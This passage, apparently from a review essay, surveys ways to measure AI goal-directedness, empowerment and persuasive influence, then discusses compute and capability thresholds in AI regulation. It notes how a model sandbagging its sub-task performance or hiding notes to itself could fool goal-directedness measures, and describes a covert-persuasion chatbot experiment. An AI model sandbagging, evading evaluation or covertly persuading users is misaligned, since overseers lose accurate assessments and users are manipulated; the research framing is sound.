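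A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because a negative β predicts its behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues point out that such behaviour could be given a negative score, though they don't do this. Without the minus sign, the score doesn't distinguish a system that steers toward an outcome from one that steers away from it.

Often an evaluator doesn't know which goal to test. For example, they might suspect that a content recommender is trying to change its users' preferences, but not know in what way. In such cases, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest score over a class of utility functions, such as all those that depend on a chosen set of variables. If the only variable is whether the mouse gets the cheese, the mouse can only prefer getting it, prefer not getting it, or be indifferent.

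The score depends heavily on the choice of variables. If they include the system's own actions, any system that behaves predictably can get the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly what it did. Measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it writes would therefore reveal very little. If the variables leave out what the system aims at, the score may be misleadingly low.

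Another theorem makes long-term goals easier to detect. If a system's choices affect next week only through their effect on tomorrow, the system must appear at least as goal-directed toward tomorrow as toward next week, so an evaluator can look for evidence in the near future. But the variables for tomorrow have to include everything through which the choices affect next week, which may be hard to ensure if the system can hide files or leave itself notes.

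### Experiments on a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a simulated 4-by-10 grid. An agent has to travel along the top of the grid to a goal worth 10 points, but the squares on the way are a cliff where it loses 10 points, and wind sometimes pushes it toward the cliff. The researchers enlarged the goal from one square to four and measured the best possible agent for each version. The table gives each agent's score on the measure for the reward it was optimizing, and for the best-fitting utility function that a search with a neural network could find.

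| Goal squares | Actual reward (nats) | Utility function found by search (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A larger goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying. The score for the actual reward falls by more than half as the goal grows from one square to three, then rises slightly at four. The search gives high scores at every goal size because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its route better than the actual reward does. With one goal square, the search gives a lower score than the actual reward, probably because it missed the best utility function. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their search gives only a lower bound.

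In another experiment, agents took a random action some of the time. An agent that did so 10 per cent of the time scored only 2.4 nats for the actual reward. At 50 per cent the score was 0.2, and at 70 per cent it was almost zero. The low score at 10 per cent is surprising, since that agent is mostly optimal. It is probably low because the formula predicts fewer serious mistakes than harmless ones, whereas this agent steps off the cliff as readily as it takes a harmless detour. A system can therefore have a goal and still score low if it makes mistakes the formula doesn't predict.

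### Ability and effort in language models

A clumsy mouse that badly wants cheese and a skilled mouse that hardly cares might both find it 80 per cent of the time. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to tell such cases apart by measuring ability separately. They define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its resources and abilities to achieve a given goal:

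goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

A score of 0 means the model does no better than random choice, and 1 means it does as well as its abilities allow.

Their tests use three to five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. A model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a typical error of 10 per cent. There are four main tasks:

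- Information gathering: measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower from two of them.
- Cognitive effort: given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height.
- Planning and execution: work out the same division and build the towers, despite random disturbances and distracting passages from Wikipedia.
- Combination: do the same without being told the heights.

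Everitt and colleagues estimate how well a model would do if it fully used its abilities by first testing it on each part of the task separately. For the two-block tower, they ask it to estimate the height of one block and record its errors. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of the same size but always picks the two blocks it estimates to be tallest. With four blocks, a random pair averages 15 cm and the best pair averages 17 cm. If the simulated builder averages 16.8 cm and the model averages 16.2 cm, the model's score is its gain over a random pair divided by the builder's gain, or 1.2/1.8 = 0.67.

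In March and April 2025, the researchers tested eight models from Google (Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash), OpenAI (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o) and Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). Newer models have since superseded all eight. The researchers also tried models that reason at length before answering, but these often made up the environment's responses, which made systematic testing difficult. The results therefore provide little evidence about how goal-directed current models are.

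Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfalls might have been due to chance. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each only once and built a poor pair of towers.

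The scores measured performance relative to ability. No model did the planning and execution task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high on it because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified pair of towers but did no better than the others on the whole task, so they scored lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about a model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse.

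One alternative explanation is that models do worse in long conversations. Everitt and colleagues tested this by leading the Gemini models through the parts of a task one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to manage the whole task themselves, so the length of the conversation was not the main cause.

The method depends on models trying harder on the small parts than on the whole. If a model put equally little effort into both, its measured ability would be too low and it could score 1. A model that deliberately underperformed on the parts could score above 1. Everitt and colleagues treat any score above 1 as a sign that they have misjudged the model's abilities, but a score of exactly 1 would not reveal that error. The method also measures only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. A model trained to keep its answers short may be pursuing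 brevity when it stops measuring blocks.

### The wrong goal, or no goal?

When a system fails at the goal it was given, it may be pursuing a different goal or none. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) separates consistent errors from inconsistent ones by measuring **error-incoherence**, the share of a model's total error that comes from variation between repeated attempts. A thermostat set to 20 °C that always holds the room at 25 °C has an error-incoherence of 0. If it instead produces 15 °C half the time and 25 °C the other half, its average is correct and its error-incoherence is 1.

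Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. Errors were less consistent on questions that led to longer reasoning, and when a model answered the same question repeatedly, its longer answers were less consistent than its shorter ones. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions but tended to make less consistent ones on the hardest. The researchers infer that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

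The post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that a rock is perfectly coherent by this definition, as is a broken model that always gives the same answer. A model whose errors are tiny but random is highly incoherent, yet it could still be pursuing a harmful goal. Both points are correct. Error-incoherence measures whether failures repeat, which is useful to know, but a repeated failure can come from a defect as easily as from a goal.

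### A mouse without cheese

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In its first counterexample to MacDermott's definition, a mouse wanders around a grid that contains no cheese. Every behavior is equally good for getting cheese, so random wandering is optimal. The paper concludes that, unless the definition is qualified, it makes any agent goal-directed toward anything the agent cannot influence.

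The formula gives a different answer, a score of 0. Since no action affects whether the mouse gets cheese, the hypothesis that it is pursuing cheese predicts only random choice, whatever β is. If the mouse always turns left, its behaviour diverges by 1 bit from both random choice and the best prediction, so its score is 0. Rajcic and Søgaard concede this in a footnote, but reply that 0 is also the highest possible score in this case, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. That is true, but they are equal because none of them provides any evidence of a goal. A mouse that is desperate for cheese would also score 0 here, and MacDermott and colleagues say that a lack of evidence doesn't show a lack of goal-directedness.

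A stone that "craves" cheese but can't move also scores 0, because it has only one possible action and log₂ 1 is 0. Everitt's method handles such cases worse, though Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that it could deal with them because it takes ability into account. Full use of the stone's abilities gives the same result as random choice, so the numerator and denominator are both 0 and the score is undefined.

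In another example, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up there whichever way it goes. The score is 0 if the only variable is whether the mouse reaches the black hole. But if the evaluator also records which side the mouse entered from, a mouse that always goes left scores 1 bit for a utility function that prefers entering from the left. Here Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the answer depends on how one describes the situation.

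Their objection about the precision of goals is more serious. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, anything yellow, or an end to its hunger. If cheese is the only yellow food in the test, all these goals predict the same behaviour and get the same score. An evaluator can separate some of them by changing the test, for example by adding a block of yellow wax. But there are always more goals that predict the same behaviour in every test so far and might predict different behaviour in the next.

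They also argue that the method becomes unworkable with a second mouse, because each mouse's best choice depends on what the other will do, and each may try to anticipate the other. If the second mouse behaves in a fixed way, an evaluator can treat it as part of the first mouse's environment and still calculate a score. But that score may not hold against a different rival, or against the same rival after it has learned to behave differently.

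### Changing the wiring

Testing a system under new conditions partly answers several of these objections. A heater whose switch is stuck on gets the maximum score for the goal of making the room as hot as possible. Levine proposes connecting a thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets too cold, the thermostat then turns on the air conditioner, which drives the temperature further from its target. A system that still reached the same temperature after such changes would give much better evidence of a goal, because it would have to keep track of what its actions now do.

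MacDermott's score describes an agent only under the conditions tested. Two almost identical agents can get very different scores if their first moves lead them to different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that testing under deliberate changes might distinguish a true goal from one that happens to fit the observed behaviour, but they leave this for future work. Such tests also have limits. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on how well an agent's past behaviour can predict its behaviour in a new environment, even assuming that a model of the world guides the agent.

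### Does agency depend on the observer?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, reach a conclusion similar to Rajcic and Søgaard's, but treat it as a starting point for a science of agency. They take agency to require a boundary between the system and its surroundings, actions that originate in the system, a goal, and behaviour that adapts to pursue it. Deciding whether a system meets each condition requires a choice, and together these choices form a **reference frame**. For example, a stick could count as part of the person wielding it or as part of the surroundings. Their argument is philosophical, not a proof, and they have not yet defined reference frames mathematically.

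A classical problem in identifying goals is that a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, because every action is then optimal. Some further principle, such as maximum entropy, has to rule out these empty explanations. In MacDermott's measure, for example, a reward of zero predicts only random choice, so this explanation scores 0 for every system, however purposeful.

A measurement that depends on a frame can still be objective. The speed of a passenger walking along a train depends on whether one measures it relative to the train or the ground, but everyone who uses the same frame gets the same answer. Likewise, two evaluators who agree on the variables, the possible goals and the test conditions will calculate the same goal-directedness. Evaluators can still disagree about which frame to use, and a developer could choose one that makes a system look harmless. Rajcic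 and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions prominently and apply the measures only in suitable settings.

### Looking inside

Some researchers look for goals in a system's internal states, while others look at its behaviour. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) compares how likely a pattern of behaviour is to arise from optimizing a randomly chosen reward with how likely it is to arise from picking a pattern at random. The score is the first probability divided by the second. If a trained classifier, starting from even odds, gives an 80 per cent probability that the behaviour came from optimizing a reward, the score is 0.8/0.2 = 4. In small simulated environments, one of the best clues was how often the agent stayed where it was, which optimizing agents did less.

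Xu and Rivera also trained a classifier on the internal activity of versions of Llama 2, a language model from Meta. It could distinguish versions trained on only one or a few words per text from versions trained on every word. They treat the first kind of training as similar to having a distant goal, but this is only an analogy. The classifier may simply have detected how each version was trained.

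Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that classifiers couldn't tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. This is weak evidence against detecting a system's goals from its internals, because many different sets of weights can perform the same task, and Xu and Rivera's language-model test used activity instead of weights.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine both approaches in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, find its way through grids with walls, and trained a classifier to reconstruct the model's map of each grid from its internal activity. The reconstructed maps were imprecise but usually placed the goal within two squares of its true position. On average, 57.9 per cent of the model's wrong moves would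 have been correct if the reconstructed map were accurate, so many of its failures may have come from a poor map rather than weak pursuit of the goal. However, some wrong moves would fit the map by chance, since at least one of the four possible moves is correct on any map where the goal is reachable.

The agent also tended to move toward keys, even useless ones. When the researchers left a key in a grid with no door to open, the agent picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were toward the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the agent had learned from games to associate keys with progress. An evaluator who tested only for the goal in the prompt would have recorded these moves as random errors.

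### Goal-directed but weak

We can tell very little about a system's power from how goal-directed it is. Suppose a thermostat turns a heater on or off once an hour and always makes the right choice for its room. It scores 1 bit per decision on MacDermott's measure, the most that two options allow, and 1 on Everitt's scale. Suppose also that an AI system controls the electricity in a city's ten districts and randomly switches each district on or off every hour. It scores 0 on both measures, but its empowerment is 10 bits because it has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible settings, and it often leaves hospitals without electricity.

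If someone then instructs the system to black out the whole city and it does so every hour, its scores for that goal rise to 10 bits per hour and 1. Its empowerment stays at 10 bits because the instruction changed only how the system uses the switches.

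## What has been measured in real AI systems?

Calculating empowerment exactly requires a list of every action an agent can take and its results. Nobody can make that list for an agent that browses the web, because it can see an enormous number of different pages and type anything into them. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) introduces EELMA, a method that instead estimates an agent's effective empowerment from recordings of its behaviour. Effective empowerment is the mutual information between the actions the agent actually takes and its future states.

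If an agent takes action a in state s and some time later is in state s*, the quantity to estimate is

log₂ [P(s*|s, a) / P(s*|s)]

This compares how likely the later state was given the action with how likely it was given the current state alone. The average over all the recordings is the effective empowerment. EELMA estimates it in four steps:

1. Sample a step from a recorded run, and then a later state from the same run. Nearer states are more likely to come up. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later state is about ten steps away on average.
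2. Convert the texts of the state, the action and the later state into lists of numbers with an embedding model, a neural network that gives similar texts similar numbers.
3. Train two estimators to pick out the real later state from among later states of other runs. One estimator sees only the current state, and the other also sees the action.
4. Subtract the first estimator's score from the second's, and average the differences.

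For example, suppose an agent on a shop's home page clicks "Orders" half the time and "Customers" the other half, then stays in the section it chose. Suppose also that one eighth of all later states in the recordings are in the orders section. An agent on the home page is four times as likely as usual to end up in the orders section, so the first estimator should give log₂ 4 = 2 bits. An agent that has also clicked "Orders" is eight times as likely, so the second should give 3 bits. The click contributed the difference, which is 1 bit.

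Training leaves each estimator's scores off by an unknown constant, and the two constants don't cancel completely. Song and colleagues describe the difference between the two estimates as a lower bound on the true value, but subtracting one lower bound from another doesn't generally give a lower bound.

A more basic problem is that recordings only show which actions predict later states, and an action can predict a state without causing it. Suppose the agent always clicks the shop's logo before working on orders and never before working on customers. Even if the click does nothing, it predicts where the agent will be later, so it could score a full bit. This can happen whenever the agent has a plan that can't be inferred from the recorded state.

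Measuring single actions can also miss influence that takes many coordinated steps. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) calls the information between single actions and future states "action empowerment". Its own method instead uses the information between skills, which are whole ways of behaving, and future states.

### Should empowerment track performance?

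Song and colleagues want a measure of general ability that doesn't require anyone to write tasks. They adapt a theorem from *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), which links empowerment to average reward under three assumptions:

- Rewards are spread at random over all states, with no kind of state favoured.
- The agent has some chance of reaching every state from its starting point.
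- The agent is more likely to choose action sequences with higher expected reward, with a degree of rationality β as in MacDermott's measure of goal-directedness.

For sufficiently distant futures, the theorem then says that

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × average reward

where e is about 2.718 and the reward includes a bonus for varied actions. The guarantee goes in only one direction. If β/e is 1, an empowerment of 0.25 guarantees an average reward of at least 0.5. An empowerment of 0.01 guarantees only 0.1, but the agent's reward could be far higher.

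Real tasks don't meet these assumptions very well. For example, people ask a web agent to find the price of a printer, not to reach a randomly chosen page. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether empowerment tracks performance in practice.

### Grids and discs

The researchers first tested EELMA in two settings small enough to calculate effective empowerment directly, by counting how often each action led to each later state. In one, GPT-4o-mini moved around a 5-by-5 grid containing boxes. In the other, Claude 3.5 Sonnet played the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving discs between three rods without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With four discs, it has 81 possible arrangements.

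EELMA's estimates were close to the directly calculated values. An agent trapped by immovable boxes had very little empowerment, one with an open route had more, and one that could push the boxes had the most. In the puzzle, empowerment was higher when the discs were spread out than when they were all on one rod. Actions that broke the rules, and so changed nothing, scored lower than valid ones in both settings.

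Real text can describe the same situation in many ways, so the researchers also had a language model reword every description. Direct counting then failed because it treats each wording as a different state. On the grid, the true average was 0.134 bits, and EELMA estimated 0.149 from the original descriptions and 0.155 from the reworded ones. On the Tower of Hanoi, the true average was 0.295 bits, and EELMA's estimate fell from 0.223 to 0.025 after rewording. EELMA can therefore miss most of an agent's influence when small details of the text matter, such as which disc is on which rod.

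For comparison, Song and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge empowerment from a definition and a summary of the recordings. They report that its answers were 10 to 25 times too high. But they asked it for a score from 0 to 10, not a number of bits, so the comparison is weak evidence about how well a language model can judge influence.

EELMA's estimates also changed when the agents were set up differently. When the researchers removed the instruction to reason in writing before acting, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle. Letting an agent see its previous three steps, instead of none, raised empowerment in the puzzle from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits. Across these variations, agents with more empowerment generally earned more reward.

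An agent that always acts the same way scores zero on effective empowerment, so a drop in the score doesn't by itself show a loss of ability. In these experiments performance also fell, so lost ability is the more likely explanation.

### Websites

The main test used WebArena, a set of working copies of websites on which agents carry out realistic tasks. The original study compared GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and o3 on GitLab (which hosts software projects), Reddit (a discussion site), an online shop, and the shop's administration pages. Effective empowerment showed no clear relationship with performance on the online shop, but correlated with it at 0.83 to 0.94 on the other three sites. Song and colleagues suggest that the shop's tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site.

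These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because each comes from only three models. Three pairs of unrelated, normally distributed numbers would have a correlation of at least 0.83 about 19 per cent of the time. GPT-4o also had the highest empowerment on every site, so the three correlations largely reflect the same fact about one model.

They depend on how one scores performance, too. The study used discounted reward, which gives less credit for a success that takes more steps. On the Reddit tasks, the results were:

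| Model | Tasks completed | Discounted reward | Effective empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.7% | 0.015 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 14.2% | 0.054 | 0.71 |
| o3 | 17.1% | 0.032 | 0.39 |

Empowerment correlates strongly with discounted reward here (0.86), but only weakly with the share of tasks completed (0.19). The model that completed the most tasks had the least empowerment. The correlation with task completion matters more if the concern is whether an agent can do something at all, rather than how quickly.

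The latest version of the study, from 2026, adds a fourth model, Qwen2.5-32B, and pools all sixteen combinations of model and site. Across these combinations, the rank correlation between empowerment and discounted reward is 0.39. If the rankings were unrelated, a correlation at least this far from zero would occur about one time in seven. Simpler statistics did worse, though, with correlations of 0.16 for the variety of pages visited, 0.09 for the variety of actions, and −0.12 for the length of the run.

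Qwen2.5-32B also left the copied Reddit site in 43 of 106 runs, most often to visit the real one. Song and colleagues think this happened mainly because the model confused the two sites. Such detours can lead to new and distinguishable pages, so they might raise an agent's empowerment without helping it do the task.

The new version also tests EELMA on τ-bench, where agents use tools to handle requests from airline and retail customers. Across three sizes of Qwen2.5, the pooled rank correlation between empowerment and performance was 0.71, but this comes from only six points. Empowerment tracked performance on the airline tasks but not on the retail tasks, where the models did too badly for there to be much performance to track. The smaller models tried a wider variety of invalid actions on the retail tasks without completing more of them.

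The conference's plain-language summary of *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* says that empowerment "reliably predicts" performance on web and customer-service tasks, but the pooled results don't support a claim that strong. Newer models have superseded all the agents in the study. None of those agents completed more than about 17 per cent of the tasks on any of the four sites, so it is unknown how EELMA would behave with agents that succeed most of the time.

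### Logging in

Song and colleagues also tested whether EELMA could detect when an agent gained access to something new. They changed the shop's administration site so that the agent was no longer logged in automatically. To do its tasks, it had to find a username and password on another page and type them in. GPT-4o did this in 137 of 182 runs when it could remember its previous step, while GPT-4o-mini never did.

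Entries of valid usernames or passwords averaged 0.365 bits, and invalid entries averaged −0.127 bits. The negative average must come from estimation error. Averaged over everything that might follow an action, the true value is the divergence between the future given the action and the future given only the current state, which is never negative. A single later state can still contribute a negative amount if the action made that state less likely. The likely causes of the error are too little data and imperfect cancellation between the two estimators. EELMA therefore underestimated the average for invalid entries by at least 0.127 bits, about a quarter of the measured gap between valid and invalid entries.

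The breakdown by type of entry is odder:

| Entry | Valid (bits) | Invalid (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Username | 0.448 | 0.170 |
| Password | 0.210 | −0.152 |

Typing a correct username scored more than twice as much as typing a correct password, even though the username gives no access without the password. This may be because an agent that has found the right username has usually found the password too, so typing the username predicts a successful login. If so, the action gets credit for what the agent does next, as with the click on the logo.

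The paper presents the login as a case of power-seeking, but the task required logging in, and the standard prompt for the web agents gives the address of the page with the passwords. The researchers had also sorted the entries into valid and invalid before comparing the two groups' scores. A monitoring system would have to pick out the important actions from everything else an agent does, and a difference between two averages doesn't show how often such a system would raise a false alarm.

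An evaluator who controls the test site could distinguish whether the agent's actions cause outcomes or only predict them by occasionally replacing an action with a random one and recording what changes. EELMA uses only recordings, so it takes fewer resources and can be applied after the fact, but it can't make this distinction.

### Influence on people

Song and colleagues acknowledge that their metric misses indirect power, such as influence over other agents' beliefs and decisions. This may be the most important kind of influence for language models. Researchers have measured it in randomized experiments that compare a control group with people an AI system tried to persuade.

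*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding comparison with human persuaders. Its four experiments included 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether they were talking to a human. The control group discussed a non-political topic with an AI system.

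The human persuaders ranged from members of the public to debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The best could win £1,000. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Some later returned for coaching, where they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. The AI systems included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

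| Human persuaders | Effect compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers made it write about as briefly and as slowly as the debaters. Its average reply shrank from 294 words to 55, and the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. It then did exactly as well as the coached debaters. These systems' influence therefore depended heavily on how much text they could send. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

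In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, and professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased it by 6.6 pence.

Most of the effect on attitudes faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. The measured influence therefore depends on the time horizon, as it does with empowerment.

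*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested how persuasive seven models were with 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, and Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

In experiments like these, researchers pay people to have a conversation about politics. In ordinary use, people may never raise the subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot service with web search, voice and other common features, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of getting used to the service, 3,160 people entered one of three groups at random:

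- For 1,422 people, the chatbot covertly argued against their existing view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the topic fitted naturally into a conversation.
- For 1,106 people, the chatbot had no such instruction.
- The remaining 632 also used the ordinary chatbot, but at the end had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

The covert instruction allowed only a sentence or two on the topic in any conversation. After eight weeks, the covert arguments had moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues calculated the share of people who would have voted for a basic income of $1,500 a month. The covert arguments moved this share by 1 percentage point (95 per cent confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), and the open conversation moved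 it by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9).

One reason for the small effect is that people seldom saw the arguments. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4 per cent of the group's conversations, and 40 per cent of the group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added features to encourage conversations about economics. This only partly explains the small effect, since adjusting for people who never received the arguments raises the estimate to only 0.068 standard deviations. The arguments were also much shorter, with a median of 54 words on basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

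Timing probably also explains part of the difference. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while most of the covert arguments had had days or weeks to fade. The covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people whose conversations in the 24 hours before the final survey gave the chatbot an opening to raise the topic, but Velez and colleagues caution that this group wasn't randomly chosen. They cancelled a second survey planned for four weeks later, so we don't know how much of the 21 points would have lasted.

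Even though the chatbot was restrained, people in the covert group were slightly more likely to say that the service was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. A company that made its chatbot push harder might have more influence in each conversation but fewer users.

### Persuasion in bits

The control groups in these experiments provide an estimate of the views people would have held without the persuasion. This is the default distribution, which the formal measures usually have to assume. But researchers still have to choose what counts as doing nothing. Velez and colleagues compared the covert chatbot with the same chatbot without the instruction, so their result measures the effect of the instruction. A comparison with people who used no chatbot would have measured the overall effect of using the covert chatbot.

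With a default distribution, one can express the results in bits. The following figures are only an illustration, because they assume that each person would otherwise have had a 50 per cent chance of supporting the side for which the chatbot argued. If an open conversation raises this to 71 per cent, the divergence from the default is

0.71 × log₂ (0.71/0.5) + 0.29 × log₂ (0.29/0.5) = 0.36 − 0.23 = 0.13 bits

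Raising the probability that a person chooses a given option from 50 to 51 per cent gives about 0.0003 bits. For a million people who decide independently, the total is about 290 bits. This total is very uncertain, because the confidence interval for the covert effect includes zero and extends to 3.7 points, which would give about 4,000 bits in total.

The number of bits also depends on the starting share. The chatbot argued against people's existing views, so the real share on its side was probably below 50 per cent at first. A rise of 21 points from 10 per cent would be 0.24 bits instead of 0.13. The results of Hackenburg and colleagues can't be converted in this way, because a point on a scale of agreement isn't a probability.

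These figures measure the influence the chatbot exerted, not its operator's empowerment. If the chatbot could argue equally well for either side, moving support to 71 or 29 per cent, the operator's empowerment from choosing a side would be 0.13 bits per person.

Bits are a poor measure of how important these effects are. For small changes, divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in probability, so an effect 21 times as large amounts to about 455 times as many bits. Moving a million people by 1 percentage point amounts to about 290 bits and gains 10,000 votes. Open conversations would reach the same total with about 2,200 people, but would gain only about 460 votes.

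The number also depends on whether we count individual votes or only the result. Suppose the million people are the whole electorate, and the proposal needs a majority. At 50 per cent support, it is equally likely to pass or fail. At 51 per cent it is almost certain to pass, because with so many people deciding independently, the total would rarely vary by more than a fraction of a point. If we count only whether the proposal passes, the campaign scores 1 bit instead of 290. If the campaign instead raised support from 45 to 46 per cent, it would still score about 290 bits counted voter by voter, but zero counted by result, because the proposal would fail either way.

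## Could any of these measures set an evaluation or a threshold?

The same persuasion campaign can score 290 bits or zero, depending on whether one counts votes or results, so a legal limit in bits would have to specify what to count. The main AI laws and company policies instead use training computation, test scores, and estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research.

### Yardsticks in use

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can change the figure. California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

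Developers can estimate compute before training starts, which makes it convenient for lawmakers, but it doesn't directly measure what a model can do. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* argues that some uses of compute add more capability than others. It calls compute an increasingly unreliable proxy, though it says compute has advantages that many alternatives lack. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that frontier AI laws largely rest on the assumption that capability comes from ever larger pretraining runs, in which a model learns to predict text. Companies were already turning to other methods, such as letting models reason for longer before answering.

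According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far less. If his figure includes all the later training that California's law counts, those models fall below the law's threshold.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many tests into one score. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, the index uses item response theory, which is also used in educational testing. This method estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability together, so two models can get comparable scores without taking all the same tests. Like utility, the scale has no natural zero or unit, but it can show trends. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best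 score began to rise 90 per cent faster in April 2024.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. Of these measures, it comes closest to attainment power because it counts goals achieved, but it covers only goals that clients would pay for.

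Some developers also have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's applies if the company observes or expects such a speed-up. In a stock-market filing in November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. That month, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. A speed-up is an effect on the world compared with a default, but nobody can observe how fast the research would have gone without AI. The speed-up is also the joint effect of the AI and the people directing it, so it doesn't show how strongly any one system steers.

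### Perplexity as a limit

On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how smart superintelligence becomes compared with people. Labs would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Altman and Brockman are concerned with what a system could do, whatever its goals, because they argue that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

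In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. The proposal does depend on a number that nobody has chosen, and it refers to a measure from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had called a week earlier for common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Pachocki doesn't say where the first limit should be or when it should take effect, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026).

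Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it hasn't seen. The model gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of log₂(1/p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and

perplexity = 2^loss

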